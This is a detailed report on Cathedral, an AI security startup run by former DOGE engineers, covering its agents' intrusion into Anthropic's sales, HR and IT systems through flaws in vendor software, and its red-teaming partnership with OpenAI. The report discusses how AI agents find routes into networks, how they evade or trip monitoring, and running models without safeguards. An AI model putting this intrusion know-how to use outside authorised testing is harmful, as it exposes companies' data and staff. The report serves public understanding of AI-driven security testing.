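Cathedral was a few months old when OpenAI invited it into the sprint. *Exclusive-DOGE alumni launch military cyber startup with $1.4 billion valuation*, a Reuters article by Jeans, first revealed the company's name and purpose on July 22, 2026. Cathedral has said little about itself since. Information about most of its founders is easier to find, because their government work led to press coverage, lawsuits and audits.

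### What DOGE was

President Trump created DOGE by executive order on January 20, 2025, officially to make the government more efficient and modernize its technology. DOGE teams inside federal agencies cut staff, contracts and grants, and more than 250,000 people left the federal workforce that year. The order also required agency heads to give DOGE's central office "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and computer systems, according to *DOGE* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. DOGE's temporary organization expired on July 4, 2026.

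### The four founders

Gavin Kliger, the chief executive, studied electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley. He then worked at LinkedIn and the data software company Databricks, according to *Gavin Kliger*, his official biography from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). In 2025 he became a senior adviser at the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, and DOGE sent him to several other agencies, including the tax service and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The news site NOTUS reported, citing court documents, that at the Department of Agriculture he approved guidance on which climate grants to cancel and suggested using AI tools he was developing to speed up the review.

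Kliger later moved to the Pentagon, where he helped launch its AI platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon named him chief data officer on March 6, 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon names former DOGE employee Gavin Kliger as new chief data officer* (2026). He was to oversee the department's AI projects, make sure they had the data they needed, and work directly with the leading AI companies. Wright found that Kliger's LinkedIn page lists the job as running from December to April. Since he was appointed in March, he probably held the title for less than two months and included his earlier Pentagon work in those dates.

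The day before Kliger's appointment, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Reuters' *Pentagon taps former DOGE official to lead its AI efforts*. Several people familiar with the matter told Jeans that Kliger was involved in the legal fight that followed, though his exact role is unclear. 凤凰网, drawing on the Washington Post, reported that other unnamed people said he took part in official exercises about what would happen if a foreign power obtained research from America's leading AI companies.

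Reuters had also reported in 2025 that Kliger reposted content from the white supremacist Nick Fuentes and from Andrew Tate, who calls himself a misogynist. Kliger said that any suggestion he supported bigots or extremists was "categorically untrue".

Luke Farritor left the University of Nebraska–Lincoln without a degree and interned at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. He is best known for his part in the Vesuvius Challenge, a competition to read papyrus scrolls charred by a volcanic eruption. In 2023 he won $40,000 for using AI to reveal ten letters inside a scroll that nobody could unroll, and he was later on the team that won the $700,000 prize. At DOGE he oversaw cost cutting at the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and buys supplies for other agencies.

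Marko Elez studied computer science at Rutgers and worked for Musk's SpaceX, X and xAI. His work at SpaceX included software updates for Starlink satellites. DOGE sent him to the Treasury, and he resigned in February 2025 after the Wall Street Journal linked him to an account with racist posts, including "Normalize Indian hate". Musk took him back after Trump and Vice President JD Vance supported his return, and he later worked at the Social Security Administration and several other agencies.

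Very little is public about Jack Stein. News reports describe him as a former DOGE engineer, but Wright found many LinkedIn profiles under that name and could not connect any of them to Cathedral.

Kliger, Farritor and Elez know how to build software, but none of them seems to have worked mainly in computer security before Cathedral. Farritor's work on the scrolls is the best public evidence of unusual talent among the founders, and it involved recognizing faint traces of ink rather than breaking into computers. A lack of security experience probably matters less now that AI agents can do much of the searching for vulnerabilities, but someone still has to decide which systems the agents may access.

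### Investors, customers and purpose

Cathedral has raised $160 million for roughly a tenth of the company, at a valuation of $1.4 billion. The venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital led the round. MacColl and Varnham O'Regan had earlier reported, in *Ex-DOGE Engineers Raise $130 Million for AI Security Startup*, that Kliger, Farritor and Stein were raising $130 million from the same two firms, so the founders may have raised more than they first intended.

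A valuation like this reflects expected future business. Constantin pointed out in July that Cathedral had disclosed no revenue or contracts, and concluded that investors were paying for the founders' government connections rather than a proven product. The investors may also have seen demonstrations that outsiders haven't, and they had some reason to expect demand because the White House had just launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses AI to handle vulnerability reports.

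Most of the important facts about Cathedral's business come from anonymous sources. Cathedral declined to comment to Jeans, and the two investment firms did not respond.

| What reports say | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| $160 million raised, at a $1.4 billion valuation | Three unnamed people; later also PitchBook, a database of private companies |
| Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia led the round and took board seats | Two unnamed people |
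| Plans for offensive and defensive cyber work for the US government | Two unnamed people |
| Cybersecurity contracts with three federal agencies | One unnamed senior official in the Trump administration |
| "Securing critical American infrastructure" | Cathedral's own profile on X |

The funding figures are probably right, although PitchBook may have taken them from the press. 凤凰网 identifies two of the directors as Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, and the investor Shaun Maguire, both of whom had supported Trump and DOGE.

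Cathedral's federal contracts are less certain. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, wrote that at least three federal agencies had contracts with the company. The claim rests on the word of one official, though that official would be in a good position to know. No public account names the agencies or gives the value of the contracts, which could be small trials or the start of a large business. The same official said the administration was working with Cathedral to play out possible conflicts involving AI.

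According to Jeans, Cathedral hoped to win military contracts for offensive and defensive AI-driven operations against adversaries such as China. A defensive operation might use AI agents to find ways into an American military network so that its owners can close them, while an offensive one might use similar agents to spy on or disrupt a foreign network. Cathedral also offers security tools to private companies, according to 凤凰网, though OpenAI seems to be the only organization that has publicly confirmed working with it.

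Cathedral's ties to the administration may help it win government work, but they are also a risk. Jeans noted that the company could lose out under a different administration, or face awkward questions about its contracts from a Democratic-controlled Congress.

### What Cathedral has shown of its technology

Cathedral's website shows only the company's name in white on a black screen. When Wright looked at its X profile in early November, it had the line about infrastructure but no posts. Cyber Daily's *Ex-DOGE engineers launch new AI firm to bolster US military cyber* (2026) reported that, as of July, the company had not explained how it would achieve its goals.

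Cathedral uses AI agents to look for ways into computer systems. Its main public demonstration is the intrusion at Anthropic, where it says its agents found a way in within 12 hours. The intrusion is good evidence that the company can get results against a serious target, but much weaker evidence of how reliable the agents are, because Cathedral has not published results from a range of targets, including those where its agents failed or raised false alarms.

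It is also unclear whether Cathedral has trained any models itself, or mainly writes instructions and tools for other companies' models. The second approach would be cheaper and is common among security startups. In the OpenAI sprint, at least, Cathedral's researchers will use OpenAI's models.

In July, Cathedral was looking to buy a data center or find a partner that could reserve computing power for it. Cyber Daily linked this to classified work, which usually has to run on approved and separate machines. Dedicated computing power would also let Cathedral run its own models without the safeguards of commercial ones, like those that got in the way of Hugging Face's investigation. $160 million would pay for a modest amount of computing by the standards of leading AI developers, but a security firm doesn't need to train a frontier model.

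### Elez and the Treasury's payment systems

Elez is the best-documented case of a founder handling sensitive government data. In January and February 2025, DOGE gained access to three payment systems at the Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which most federal bodies use to make payments. The two main systems that Elez could use had paid out a combined total of more than $5.45 trillion in the previous fiscal year.

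GAO published its findings on this access in April 2026. The bureau had not fully followed its own security rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Worker Got Treasury Payment Data Without Security Checks* (2026). MeriTalk reported that the bureau gave a DOGE employee a laptop without making sure that the employee had agreed to those rules, and without preventing data from leaving the bureau. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators noted that a DOGE employee also sent GSA unencrypted information about foreign aid payments, potentially exposing personal details of more than 350 people.

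The description of that email fits Elez. A court filing in March 2025 alleged that he had broken Treasury policy by emailing an unencrypted spreadsheet of personal information to other members of the administration. TechCrunch reported that the spreadsheet contained names, transaction types and amounts of money.

The bureau also gave Elez more access than it had intended. The Treasury first said that he could only read the payment systems. On February 11, 2025, it told a court that he had mistakenly received permission to make changes as well. The government maintained that he never used this permission. The Treasury had already cut off his access on February 5, the day before he resigned.

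GAO's findings reflect badly on both the bureau and the employee. The bureau decided what to put on the laptop and who would get it, and an employee who never agreed to the rules may not have known all of them. Still, a software engineer should know not to send people's payment details without encryption.

The senators' letter describes a different weakness involving another DOGE employee, who had "over the shoulder" access. This person could not log in, but could ask the bureau's staff to show them any payment data. It is as if the furniture shop let a consultant stand behind the bookkeeper and ask to see customers' invoices. The shop's computer would record which invoices the bookkeeper opened, but not which ones the consultant had asked for. The bureau could not give investigators a list of what the DOGE employee had seen.

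In June, the Treasury inspector general's *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026) gave a more mixed verdict, as it also found weaknesses and deficiencies. The senators said this audit supported GAO's findings. Meanwhile, a federal judge had restricted DOGE's access to sensitive Treasury systems, then changed the order to allow some access, according to Government Executive (2026).

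### What auditors could not establish elsewhere

GAO also spent 18 months examining DOGE's access at six other agencies. Bracken (2026) reports in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* that the Department of Education, the CFPB, the Securities and Exchange Commission and NOAA, the weather and oceans agency, gave GAO incomplete information, while the Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not engage with the audit. Two of the six disputed GAO's authority to investigate, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*.

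In September 2026, GAO concluded that Congress and the public lacked assurance that DOGE had protected data at several agencies. That doesn't mean anyone leaked or misused the data. The agencies may have had good records they didn't want to share, or poor ones they were embarrassed to show.

Kliger had worked at one of the six, the CFPB, where staff learned in February 2025 that he and other DOGE members would need access to the bureau's data and systems. The audit therefore neither clears him nor shows that he did anything wrong there. The New York Times reported that officials at the tax service barred him from seeing taxpayers' personal information, which suggests that at least one agency set a sensible limit on his access.

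The most serious accusation against DOGE in these reports is unproven. In 2025, a whistleblower at the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and workers, said DOGE had secretly extracted large amounts of the agency's data. The board's inspector general was still investigating in April 2026, according to Government Executive. It would be unfair to hold the accusation against Cathedral's founders without evidence that any of them took part.

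### The xAI key on GitHub

Elez made another security mistake after he left the Treasury. In July 2025, he published code on GitHub and accidentally included an API key, a secret string of characters that lets a program use an online service. The key gave access to at least 52 of xAI's models. A security consultant spotted it, and the code soon disappeared from GitHub.

Programmers often make this mistake, and the key belonged to a private company rather than the government. But finding such keys before attackers do is a basic service that security firms sell.

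## How Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, Cathedral told Anthropic that its AI agents had got into some of Anthropic's internal systems through flaws in other companies' business software. Both companies agree on that but disagree about how long the work took, whether Cathedral followed the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty and reported everything it did, and what the episode means for national security. Most of the public details come from the Washington Post, which reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report and published its article on October 26.

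### From the first attempt to the repair

Cathedral's researchers first targeted software that Anthropic had written itself. An Anthropic spokesperson said the researchers spent several days trying to break in and failed, according to 凤凰网's account of the Post article. They then turned to commercial products that Anthropic and many other companies use for administration and sales. Cathedral says its agents found a way through these products to sensitive data in less than 12 hours.

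Cathedral reported its findings through the bounty program and also notified the makers of the software. Anthropic cut off Cathedral's access, closed the route and informed federal officials. It stopped using the affected products until their makers confirmed they had fixed the flaws.

Switching a product off is the quickest way for a customer to protect itself, but it can disrupt the business. The furniture shop could manage without its staff chat for a week, but if it switched off its payroll software, staff would soon go unpaid.

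News reports disagree about when Cathedral told Anthropic about its findings. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) gives October 26, and 凤凰网's opening sentence gives October 29. Both are probably the dates of news articles, because 凤凰网 also reports that Cathedral said it had disclosed the findings earlier in the month.

It is also unclear how much Anthropic's own monitoring helped. A spokesperson quoted by Tangermann said the monitoring had flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic shut off the access "the same day". If that means the day of the alert, Anthropic's staff recognized an intruder and acted without help. If it means the day of Cathedral's report, staff may not have acted on the alert until then. Either way, the agents had already reached sensitive data, and the word "some" suggests that the monitoring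 missed part of what they did.

### What the agents reached

Cathedral's draft lists the most sensitive material. Yildirim reported that Anthropic described the same intrusion more mildly, as access to a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems.

| Data | Did the agents reach it? | According to |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting transcripts | Yes | Cathedral |
| Salaries and details of job offers | Yes | Cathedral |
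| Slack messages, some about advanced AI models | Yes | Cathedral |
| Business contacts at customers and partners | Some were in the systems reached | Anthropic |
| Basic user account records | Some were in the systems reached | Anthropic |
| Customers' conversations with Claude | No | Anthropic |
| Source code | No | Anthropic |
| Model weights | No | Anthropic |

Anthropic has the access records, so it is in the best position to know what the agents did not reach, and Cathedral does not seem to have contradicted its account. But no outsider has confirmed those three rows. Neither company has published any quantities, such as how many meeting transcripts the agents opened.

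The most important fact in Anthropic's favor is that Cathedral did not get code or model weights. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its developer's controls, which is not possible with business data such as a salary list.

Still, a spy could use much of what the agents reached. Anthropic said they reached no source code, but Slack messages about an unreleased model could also contain technical secrets. They might reveal which experiments had failed, which would save a rival the cost of repeating them. Pay and job-offer details could help a foreign intelligence service choose employees to approach. Business contacts make it easier to write a convincing fraudulent email.

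### Why a company's suppliers can let intruders in

Suppose the furniture shop has fixed every flaw in its own website. It still uses three outside companies to run its payroll, host its chat and transcribe its meetings.

Some of the shop's data then sits entirely on other companies' computers. An intruder who finds a flaw in the payroll service can read everyone's salary without touching anything the shop built.

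The connections between products are a less obvious danger. Business software is more useful when products work together, so the shop may allow the transcription service to read the manager's calendar and post summaries in the staff chat. The manager approves this once, and the service then holds a digital key that works without anybody logging in. An intruder who takes over the service can use the key too. If the manager let the service read every chat channel when it only needed to post in one, the intruder can read every channel. In the shop's records, the intruder's activity may look like the service's normal work.

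IT products can be even more dangerous, because some of them create accounts or reset passwords for a whole company. Anthropic has confirmed that Cathedral got into some of its IT systems, but it hasn't confirmed what those systems could do. Cathedral hasn't said publicly which kind of weakness its agents used.

Attackers also have reason to study this sort of software because a flaw in a popular payroll service may expose thousands of its customers, while a flaw in the shop's own website lets them into only that shop. Chowdhary similarly says that every company that buys software from vendors has this exposure, whether or not it builds AI models. This shared exposure also explains why Cathedral kept the vendors' names secret.

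In April 2026, unauthorized people had already gained access through a contractor to Anthropic's Mythos, a model the company had restricted because of its hacking ability. One expert told SiliconANGLE (2026) that the controlled release had "failed at its weakest link" and called access controls "a policy, not an architecture", meaning that a company can have a rule about who may use a system without building the system to enforce it.

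凤凰网 reported that Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon thought the company irresponsible for relying on ordinary business software to handle dangerous technology, and that he objected on X to a private company launching such technology from a Slack workspace. Coxon, who did research on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned on September 8 and left the AI industry, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). By the end of October, the public knew that Cathedral's agents had been reading messages in Anthropic's Slack.

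### What Alex Stamos concluded

The Post asked Alex Stamos, the security chief at Cognition, to review Cathedral's draft. Stamos, who used to direct the Stanford Internet Observatory, said the researchers had found a significant problem. He thought Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, though he acknowledged that connected applications are a hard problem for every company.

His opinion is the most useful outside one available, because he read the draft and works for neither company. He does have some interest in the matter, since Cognition makes AI coding tools, as Anthropic does. More importantly, he was reviewing Cathedral's account of its own work. An experienced reader can tell from such a draft whether the flaws were serious, but not whether Cathedral left anything out.

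His criticism seems fair. A company can't repair a supplier's code, but it can limit how much an intruder would gain from a flaw in it, even before anyone finds the flaw. It can remove unused connections, limit each product to the data it needs, delete old transcripts, and keep discussion of unreleased models in a system with few connections. These precautions are tedious, and staff tend to dislike them because connected software is convenient.

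### Under 12 hours or several days

Cathedral's "less than 12 hours" became the headline figure, and Anthropic responded that the researchers had already spent days on failed attempts. Both accounts can be right, because Cathedral and Anthropic start counting at different moments.

Suppose the researchers worked on Anthropic's own software for four days, eight hours a day, and then ran agents against the business software for 11 hours. Cathedral could truthfully say that its agents found a way in within 12 hours. Anthropic could just as truthfully say that the whole attempt took most of a week. (Neither company has published a breakdown, so these figures are invented.)

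Anthropic's longer count is a fairer measure of the whole attack. The company's main defenses held, but someone who reads only that AI agents broke into a leading AI company in 12 hours might think the agents had got through them. The defenses' success is only moderately good evidence that Anthropic's own code is secure, because a government could keep trying for months.

The shorter count, 12 hours, is a better guide to what happens next. Cathedral spent days learning that the business software was the easier route, but anyone who has read the news can now start there. Most companies should probably pay more attention to the shorter count, because they use the same kinds of products as Anthropic and have far fewer people monitoring them.

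Even so, 12 hours is a poor measure of the amount of work, because Cathedral hasn't said how many agents it used. A hundred agents running for 12 hours would do 1,200 hours of searching. It also isn't clear whether the figure includes the time people spent choosing which products to test and preparing the agents. It covers finding paths to the data, so it doesn't include any further time spent reading the data and writing the report.

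### Whether the bounty's rules allowed it

Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully following the rules of its bounty program. News reports mostly link the accusation to incomplete disclosure. It is unclear whether Anthropic also objects to Cathedral testing suppliers' software at all.

That objection would have been easy to make under the rules of Anthropic's older vulnerability disclosure program, which took reports from outsiders until May 7, 2026. The rules excluded systems "owned, operated, or controlled by any third party", including Anthropic's service providers, even if the system had an Anthropic web address. Anthropic then closed the program and directed everyone to its bug bounty, which runs on HackerOne (Anthropic, 2026).

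The bounty rules that Anthropic published the same day do not contain the exclusion. They mention a possible $100 reward for flaws that third parties fix in coordination with Anthropic, so the company evidently expected some reports about software it didn't write. But that might only mean a component inside one of Anthropic's own products, rather than a payroll service. The rules also refer to "core" assets without defining them, so a separate list of systems may settle the question. Anthropic could also have revised the rules between May and October.

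Chowdhary wrote that Cathedral worked under Anthropic's "vulnerability disclosure program", which was the name of an older program that was no longer taking submissions. Other reports mention the bounty, so Chowdhary was probably using the term loosely. Cathedral can reasonably argue, based on the text from May, that Anthropic had not ruled out suppliers' software.

Anthropic's permission wouldn't cover tests of servers run by the makers of the business software it uses. Those companies would have to give their own permission, and nobody has reported whether Cathedral had it. OpenAI's 2023 bounty rules avoided some of this difficulty by limiting what researchers could look for at outside companies.

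Anthropic's rules on data are much clearer than its rules on suppliers. Researchers may not exploit a flaw "beyond what is minimally required to reasonably prove" that it exists. They may not deliberately read messages or other data stored on Anthropic's systems, and they may not download or keep what they find. Cathedral says it followed best practice and kept its access to data to the absolute minimum.

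Researchers could reasonably disagree about what the minimum is. Anthropic also requires a working proof of concept with every report, so a researcher who claims to have reached its Slack has to prove it. A list of channel names or a single harmless message might be enough. Cathedral's draft mentions several kinds of sensitive data and the subject of some of the Slack messages, so a researcher or an agent must have looked at some of the content. Without knowing how much, outsiders can't judge whether Cathedral went too far.

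AI agents make the exception for accidents harder to apply. An agent looking for sensitive data may have to read hundreds of files to work out which ones are sensitive. No person at Cathedral has to see those files, but their text still passes through whatever computers run the model. If a researcher told the agent to look for sensitive data, it is hard to call the reading accidental.

Breaking the rules could have legal consequences. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who make a good-faith effort to follow its policy, but it reserves the right to decide who has done so, and it could decide that Cathedral had lost this protection. Nobody has reported a lawsuit or a threat of one, and telling federal officials about an intrusion doesn't amount to accusing the intruder of a crime.

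The reward is unlikely to have motivated Cathedral, which had just raised $160 million. But if Anthropic pays only $100 for a flaw that a supplier has to fix, almost no freelancers who need the money will spend a week testing suppliers' software, even though Cathedral got in through such software. Companies that want outsiders to search for these flaws would have to pay more, and would first need their suppliers' agreement.

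### Whether Cathedral reported everything it did

Anthropic says that Cathedral did not disclose all of its activity inside Anthropic's systems. One of the bounty's rules covers disclosure: "If you inadvertently access any data, you will report such access to us".

Cathedral reportedly says in its defense that it accessed very little data. That doesn't quite answer the accusation that its report was incomplete, since a researcher could open only ten files and still leave three of them out. Cathedral's spokesperson declined to comment to the press, and Anthropic hasn't said publicly what it thinks is missing, so outsiders have no evidence for the accusation.

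An incomplete report can cause trouble. A researcher might tell the furniture shop about the missing check and admit to opening ten invoices, when the shop's records show that a stranger opened 40. The researcher may have opened the other 30 too, or a thief may have found the same flaw. Because the shop can't rule out a thief, it may have to warn 30 customers and spend days investigating something the researcher could have cleared up in one sentence.

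Anthropic says it has no evidence that anyone except Cathedral exploited the flaws. To be confident that no one else did, it would have to match the suspicious activity in its records to Cathedral, including anything Cathedral didn't report. The bounty rules help by requiring researchers to label their requests with their HackerOne name. But a supplier's product may not record the label or pass it on to Anthropic, so the rule probably helps less with the route Cathedral used.

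Any omission could be accidental. Someone running a group of agents depends on the agents' logs to know what they opened, whereas a person testing by hand can roughly remember. If the logs are incomplete, or nobody reads them closely, the report will be incomplete too. A third party could establish who is right by comparing Cathedral's logs with the records of Anthropic and its suppliers, without publishing any of the data.

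The rules also ask researchers not to reveal a flaw to the public or a third party until Anthropic confirms in writing that they may. Cathedral was free to warn the makers of the business software, because Anthropic promises never to restrict reports to other organizations about those organizations' services. Showing the draft to anyone else is harder to reconcile with the rule. The Post, Stamos and government officials saw the draft, but nobody has said who gave it to them. Anthropic may have given permission beforehand, or the draft may have left out the details of the flaws. Press accounts of Anthropic's complaints don't mention this point.

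### Whether Cathedral overstated the danger to the country

Cathedral wrote that its findings showed a serious gap between new methods of attack and the defenses around America's most vulnerable technology. It called the findings "a wake-up call for every company in America". Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security.

A senior Trump administration official, speaking anonymously, took Cathedral's side. The official said the draft had circulated inside the government and caused concern. The official, who compared Anthropic's technology to nuclear weapons material, was shocked by how quickly Cathedral had got into the company's sensitive systems. If "a bunch of kids who have just started a company" could do it, the official said, the Chinese might not be far behind.

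Other evidence supports the official's point about China. Chowdhary recalls Anthropic's November 2025 statement that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack roughly 30 organizations. More recently, according to Yildirim, a Chinese-speaking hacker used agents powered by Claude Code and the Chinese model DeepSeek to get into more than 100 of the over 1,200 business websites they targeted. Many of those websites were presumably easier targets than Anthropic, but the attacks suggest that foreign attackers already use methods like Cathedral's, and a government's hackers would have no reason to stop at the minimum.

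The comparison with nuclear material is much weaker. Cathedral reached chat messages and human resources data, but the comparison would fit the theft of the weights of Anthropic's most capable model. Stealing the messages and data could help a foreign government learn about Anthropic's work, but would not give it the model.

Nobody knows how much further the agents could have gone. Anthropic's assurance about code and weights covers only what happened in October. An intruder with weeks to spare and no rules to follow might have found a way from the IT systems to the research systems. Cathedral was not supposed to try, and if it kept to the minimum, as it says, it didn't. Anthropic could find out by paying a red team to start from the same business systems and try to reach the research systems.

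Cathedral therefore seems right that ordinary business software gives spies a useful way into a leading AI developer, though Anthropic also seems right that no one obtained its models through the intrusion.

Each of them also had something to gain from its version. Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and news of the extraordinary risks it had listed for investors appeared on the same day as the Post's article (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The anonymous official was not neutral either, since the administration was working with Cathedral and was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic.

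### Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon

That dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk in March 2026. 凤凰网 says the designation put the company on a list of suppliers banned from federal systems. Anthropic fought the decision, and by October a judge had said the blacklisting was illegal, according to an earlier report that Yildirim links to.

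The Pentagon's "supply-chain risk" dispute with Anthropic was about the conditions the company placed on the use of Claude. Cathedral did find a weakness in Anthropic's supply chain seven months later, but a flaw in third-party sales software doesn't show that the Pentagon was right to ban Anthropic.

The conflict affects how people read the intrusion. Gavin Kliger, one of Cathedral's founders, was reportedly involved on the Pentagon's side of the conflict before he left the government, and his company then chose to test Anthropic. People familiar with the matter said Cathedral wanted to draw attention to security problems at leading American AI developers generally. No public evidence contradicts that, and the flaws were real whatever the motive. But Anthropic might understandably have been more suspicious of the report than of one from a stranger, and an official who already distrusted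 Anthropic might have been more willing to believe the worst about it.

The administration's position is also a little awkward. Part of the government considers Anthropic's technology so valuable that a break-in at the company's sales and HR systems is a national security matter, while the Pentagon tried to keep the same technology out of its own systems. Someone could hold both views if they thought the models were powerful but the company was a bad supplier. But then the sensible response to Cathedral's findings would be to help Anthropic protect itself, and none of the reports mentions any help.

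### What has happened since

By early December 2026, Cathedral did not appear to have published its report. No one had publicly named the vendors or described the flaws, and neither company had announced a bounty payment. Delaying publication can protect the vendors' other customers. Anthropic switched the products back on after the vendors confirmed the repairs, but other customers may still have to install an update or change their settings, and they would be at risk if the details came out first.

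The shorter disclosure deadlines that Anthropic announced on November 16 apply to flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software, and were not a response to Cathedral. According to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, a separate policy generally covers reports from outsiders about Anthropic's own systems.

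## What Cathedral will do for OpenAI and the objections to choosing it

OpenAI named Cathedral as its partner a week after the Washington Post reported the intrusion at Anthropic. During the sprint, Cathedral's researchers will work alongside OpenAI's teams, using OpenAI's models "to challenge our defenses", as OpenAI put it. Neither company has published much more about the arrangement, and a good contract may already cover some of the risks that objectors raise.

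### What the companies have disclosed

Kliger said the work combines OpenAI's models and security expertise with Cathedral's research. He may have meant that Cathedral will bring its own instructions and tools for running agents, or only that its staff will bring their experience. OpenAI also referred to "security partners", so other firms may take part, though it named only Cathedral.

By early December, the companies did not seem to have disclosed:

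- how OpenAI will pay Cathedral, if at all. A fee for each finding would encourage Cathedral to report many small flaws, while a fixed fee would let it spend a month on one difficult route.
- when the work will start and how long it will last.
- which systems Cathedral may test. OpenAI said the firm would help protect "our platforms", which suggests products such as ChatGPT, but it might also include the research systems that hold model weights.
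- whether Cathedral's researchers can see source code, staff messages or customers' conversations.
- which models they will use, and with which safeguards turned off.
- whether Cathedral can publish what it finds, and whether OpenAI has to approve the text.
- what Cathedral must delete afterwards, and whether it keeps its access to the models.

Some of this secrecy is sensible, because knowing the dates and the systems could help an attacker. But OpenAI could publish the rules on payment, publication and deletion without helping anyone break in.

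### OpenAI's other outside testers

SpecterOps, which OpenAI hired in 2025, runs its simulated attacks continuously rather than in a short burst, according to OpenAI. Repeated attacks can show whether the defenses are improving. The two companies were also working on training material to make OpenAI's models better at security. OpenAI hasn't said whether it will train models on Cathedral's work too. If it does, it will get a record of how skilled people attack a large company, which could stay useful long after OpenAI fixes the flaws they found.

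Hacktron's work, announced on November 6, is narrower. EconoTimes reported that the firm will test whether OpenAI's systems are secure when they interact with outside services. OpenAI gave the firm access to Daybreak Red, a restricted tier of Daybreak, for this work.

OpenAI had seen Hacktron's skill firsthand in July. According to *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), by three researchers with the online names rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, they took control of OpenAI's community forum early on July 25 and reported it within hours. That afternoon they showed that they could also get into employees' accounts, added this to their report and stopped testing. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first report and paid them $6,500 on September 1.

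OpenAI paid the firm but reprimanded it for testing the forum, which another company, Discourse, hosts. OpenAI pointed out that its bounty rules had "explicitly excluded" testing there, and it paid only for the flaw on its own side. Two months later, it invited the firm to test OpenAI's connections to outside services.

OpenAI's safety assessors have clearer publication terms than any of these security firms. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, outside organizations that study the behavior and inner workings of AI models. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

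| Outside group | Announced | Task | Publication terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecterOps | March 2025 | Continuous simulated attacks on corporate, cloud and live production systems | None known |
| Cathedral | November 2, 2026 | Challenging OpenAI's defenses during the sprint | None known |
| Hacktron | November 6, 2026 | Testing connections to outside services | None known |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Mid-November 2026 | Safety assessments within an agreed scope | Independent publication, with possible redactions and delays |

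Some of the difference is justified. A safety assessor's report is meant to inform the public, while a security tester's report is mainly for the engineers who have to repair the flaws, and would help attackers if it came out too early. That justifies delaying publication, but not preventing it permanently. Hacktron published its account of the July break-in seven weeks after OpenAI fixed the flaw, leaving out a link at OpenAI's request. OpenAI could let Cathedral publish its findings in the same way.

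### What invited testers can do that bounty hunters cannot

A bounty hunter usually has to stop once they have proved that a flaw exists. Hacktron's researchers believed the employees' accounts could have given them access to many connected services. Instead of looking, they used one account to propose a harmless change to OpenAI's code, which proved their access without showing them anything sensitive. This was responsible, but it meant nobody learned how far a spy could have gone.

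OpenAI can authorize an invited team to continue. It could give Cathedral an ordinary employee's laptop and ask the researchers to try to reach the model weights. OpenAI would then learn either which barriers stopped them or which weak points let them through, including some that would look harmless in separate bounty reports.

Invited testers can also check whether the defenders notice an attack, whereas a bounty hunter who set off alarms on purpose would probably be breaking the rules. OpenAI could warn only a few managers and see how long the security team takes to respond. This practice would be useful because in June, OpenAI staff investigated an alarm and let the test that triggered it continue, weeks before the company's agents got into Hugging Face.

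A fee can also pay for a search that finds nothing. If a good team spends three weeks on a login system without getting in, OpenAI has some evidence that the system is secure. Bounty hunters don't normally report failed attempts, so OpenAI can't tell whether a product with no reported flaws is secure or whether nobody has tried very hard to break in.

Bounties can also pay badly for the effort involved. Hacktron's $6,500 matches the 2023 limit for an ordinary finding, which suggests that OpenAI hadn't raised the limit before November. A critical flaw in a core product can now earn up to $30,000, but Hacktron received its payment about a month too early to qualify for the difference. A contract is probably worth much more to three specialists than either amount.

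Even an invited team would still need permission from OpenAI's suppliers to test their servers.

### Few public reactions

Few people have commented on the record about the partnership. Kliger said OpenAI was "setting an important example" by working with outside firms, but Kliger heads the firm OpenAI had just chosen, so the praise is unsurprising.

Some of the press coverage was critical. Wright called Cathedral "shadowy", mocked its nearly empty website and recounted the founders' time at DOGE, including the scandal over Elez's posts. EconoTimes reported the partnership without judging it.

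No independent security professional, politician or OpenAI employee speaking for themselves seems to have taken a public position on OpenAI's choice. Alex Stamos praised Cathedral's findings at Anthropic before OpenAI announced the partnership, so his praise is evidence of the firm's skill rather than an endorsement of the partnership.

The closest thing to a reaction from Anthropic is an X post, quoted by Wright, that also concerns the intrusion. In it, Logan Graham, Anthropic's cybersecurity lead, called Cathedral's approach "unusual and out of scope" because it relied on several flaws in third-party software. So Anthropic's complaint covers the route Cathedral took as well as incomplete disclosure. The bounty rules that Anthropic published in May didn't clearly forbid that route.

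### The founders' record with sensitive data

Wright criticized the founders mostly for their politics and secrecy. Their record with data matters more for a security contractor, although nobody seems to have publicly raised it as an objection to the partnership. While at DOGE, Elez allegedly emailed an unencrypted spreadsheet of personal information, and he later accidentally published a key to xAI's models. At OpenAI, Cathedral's researchers could come across passwords, customer data and a list of unfixed flaws that would be extremely useful to an attacker.

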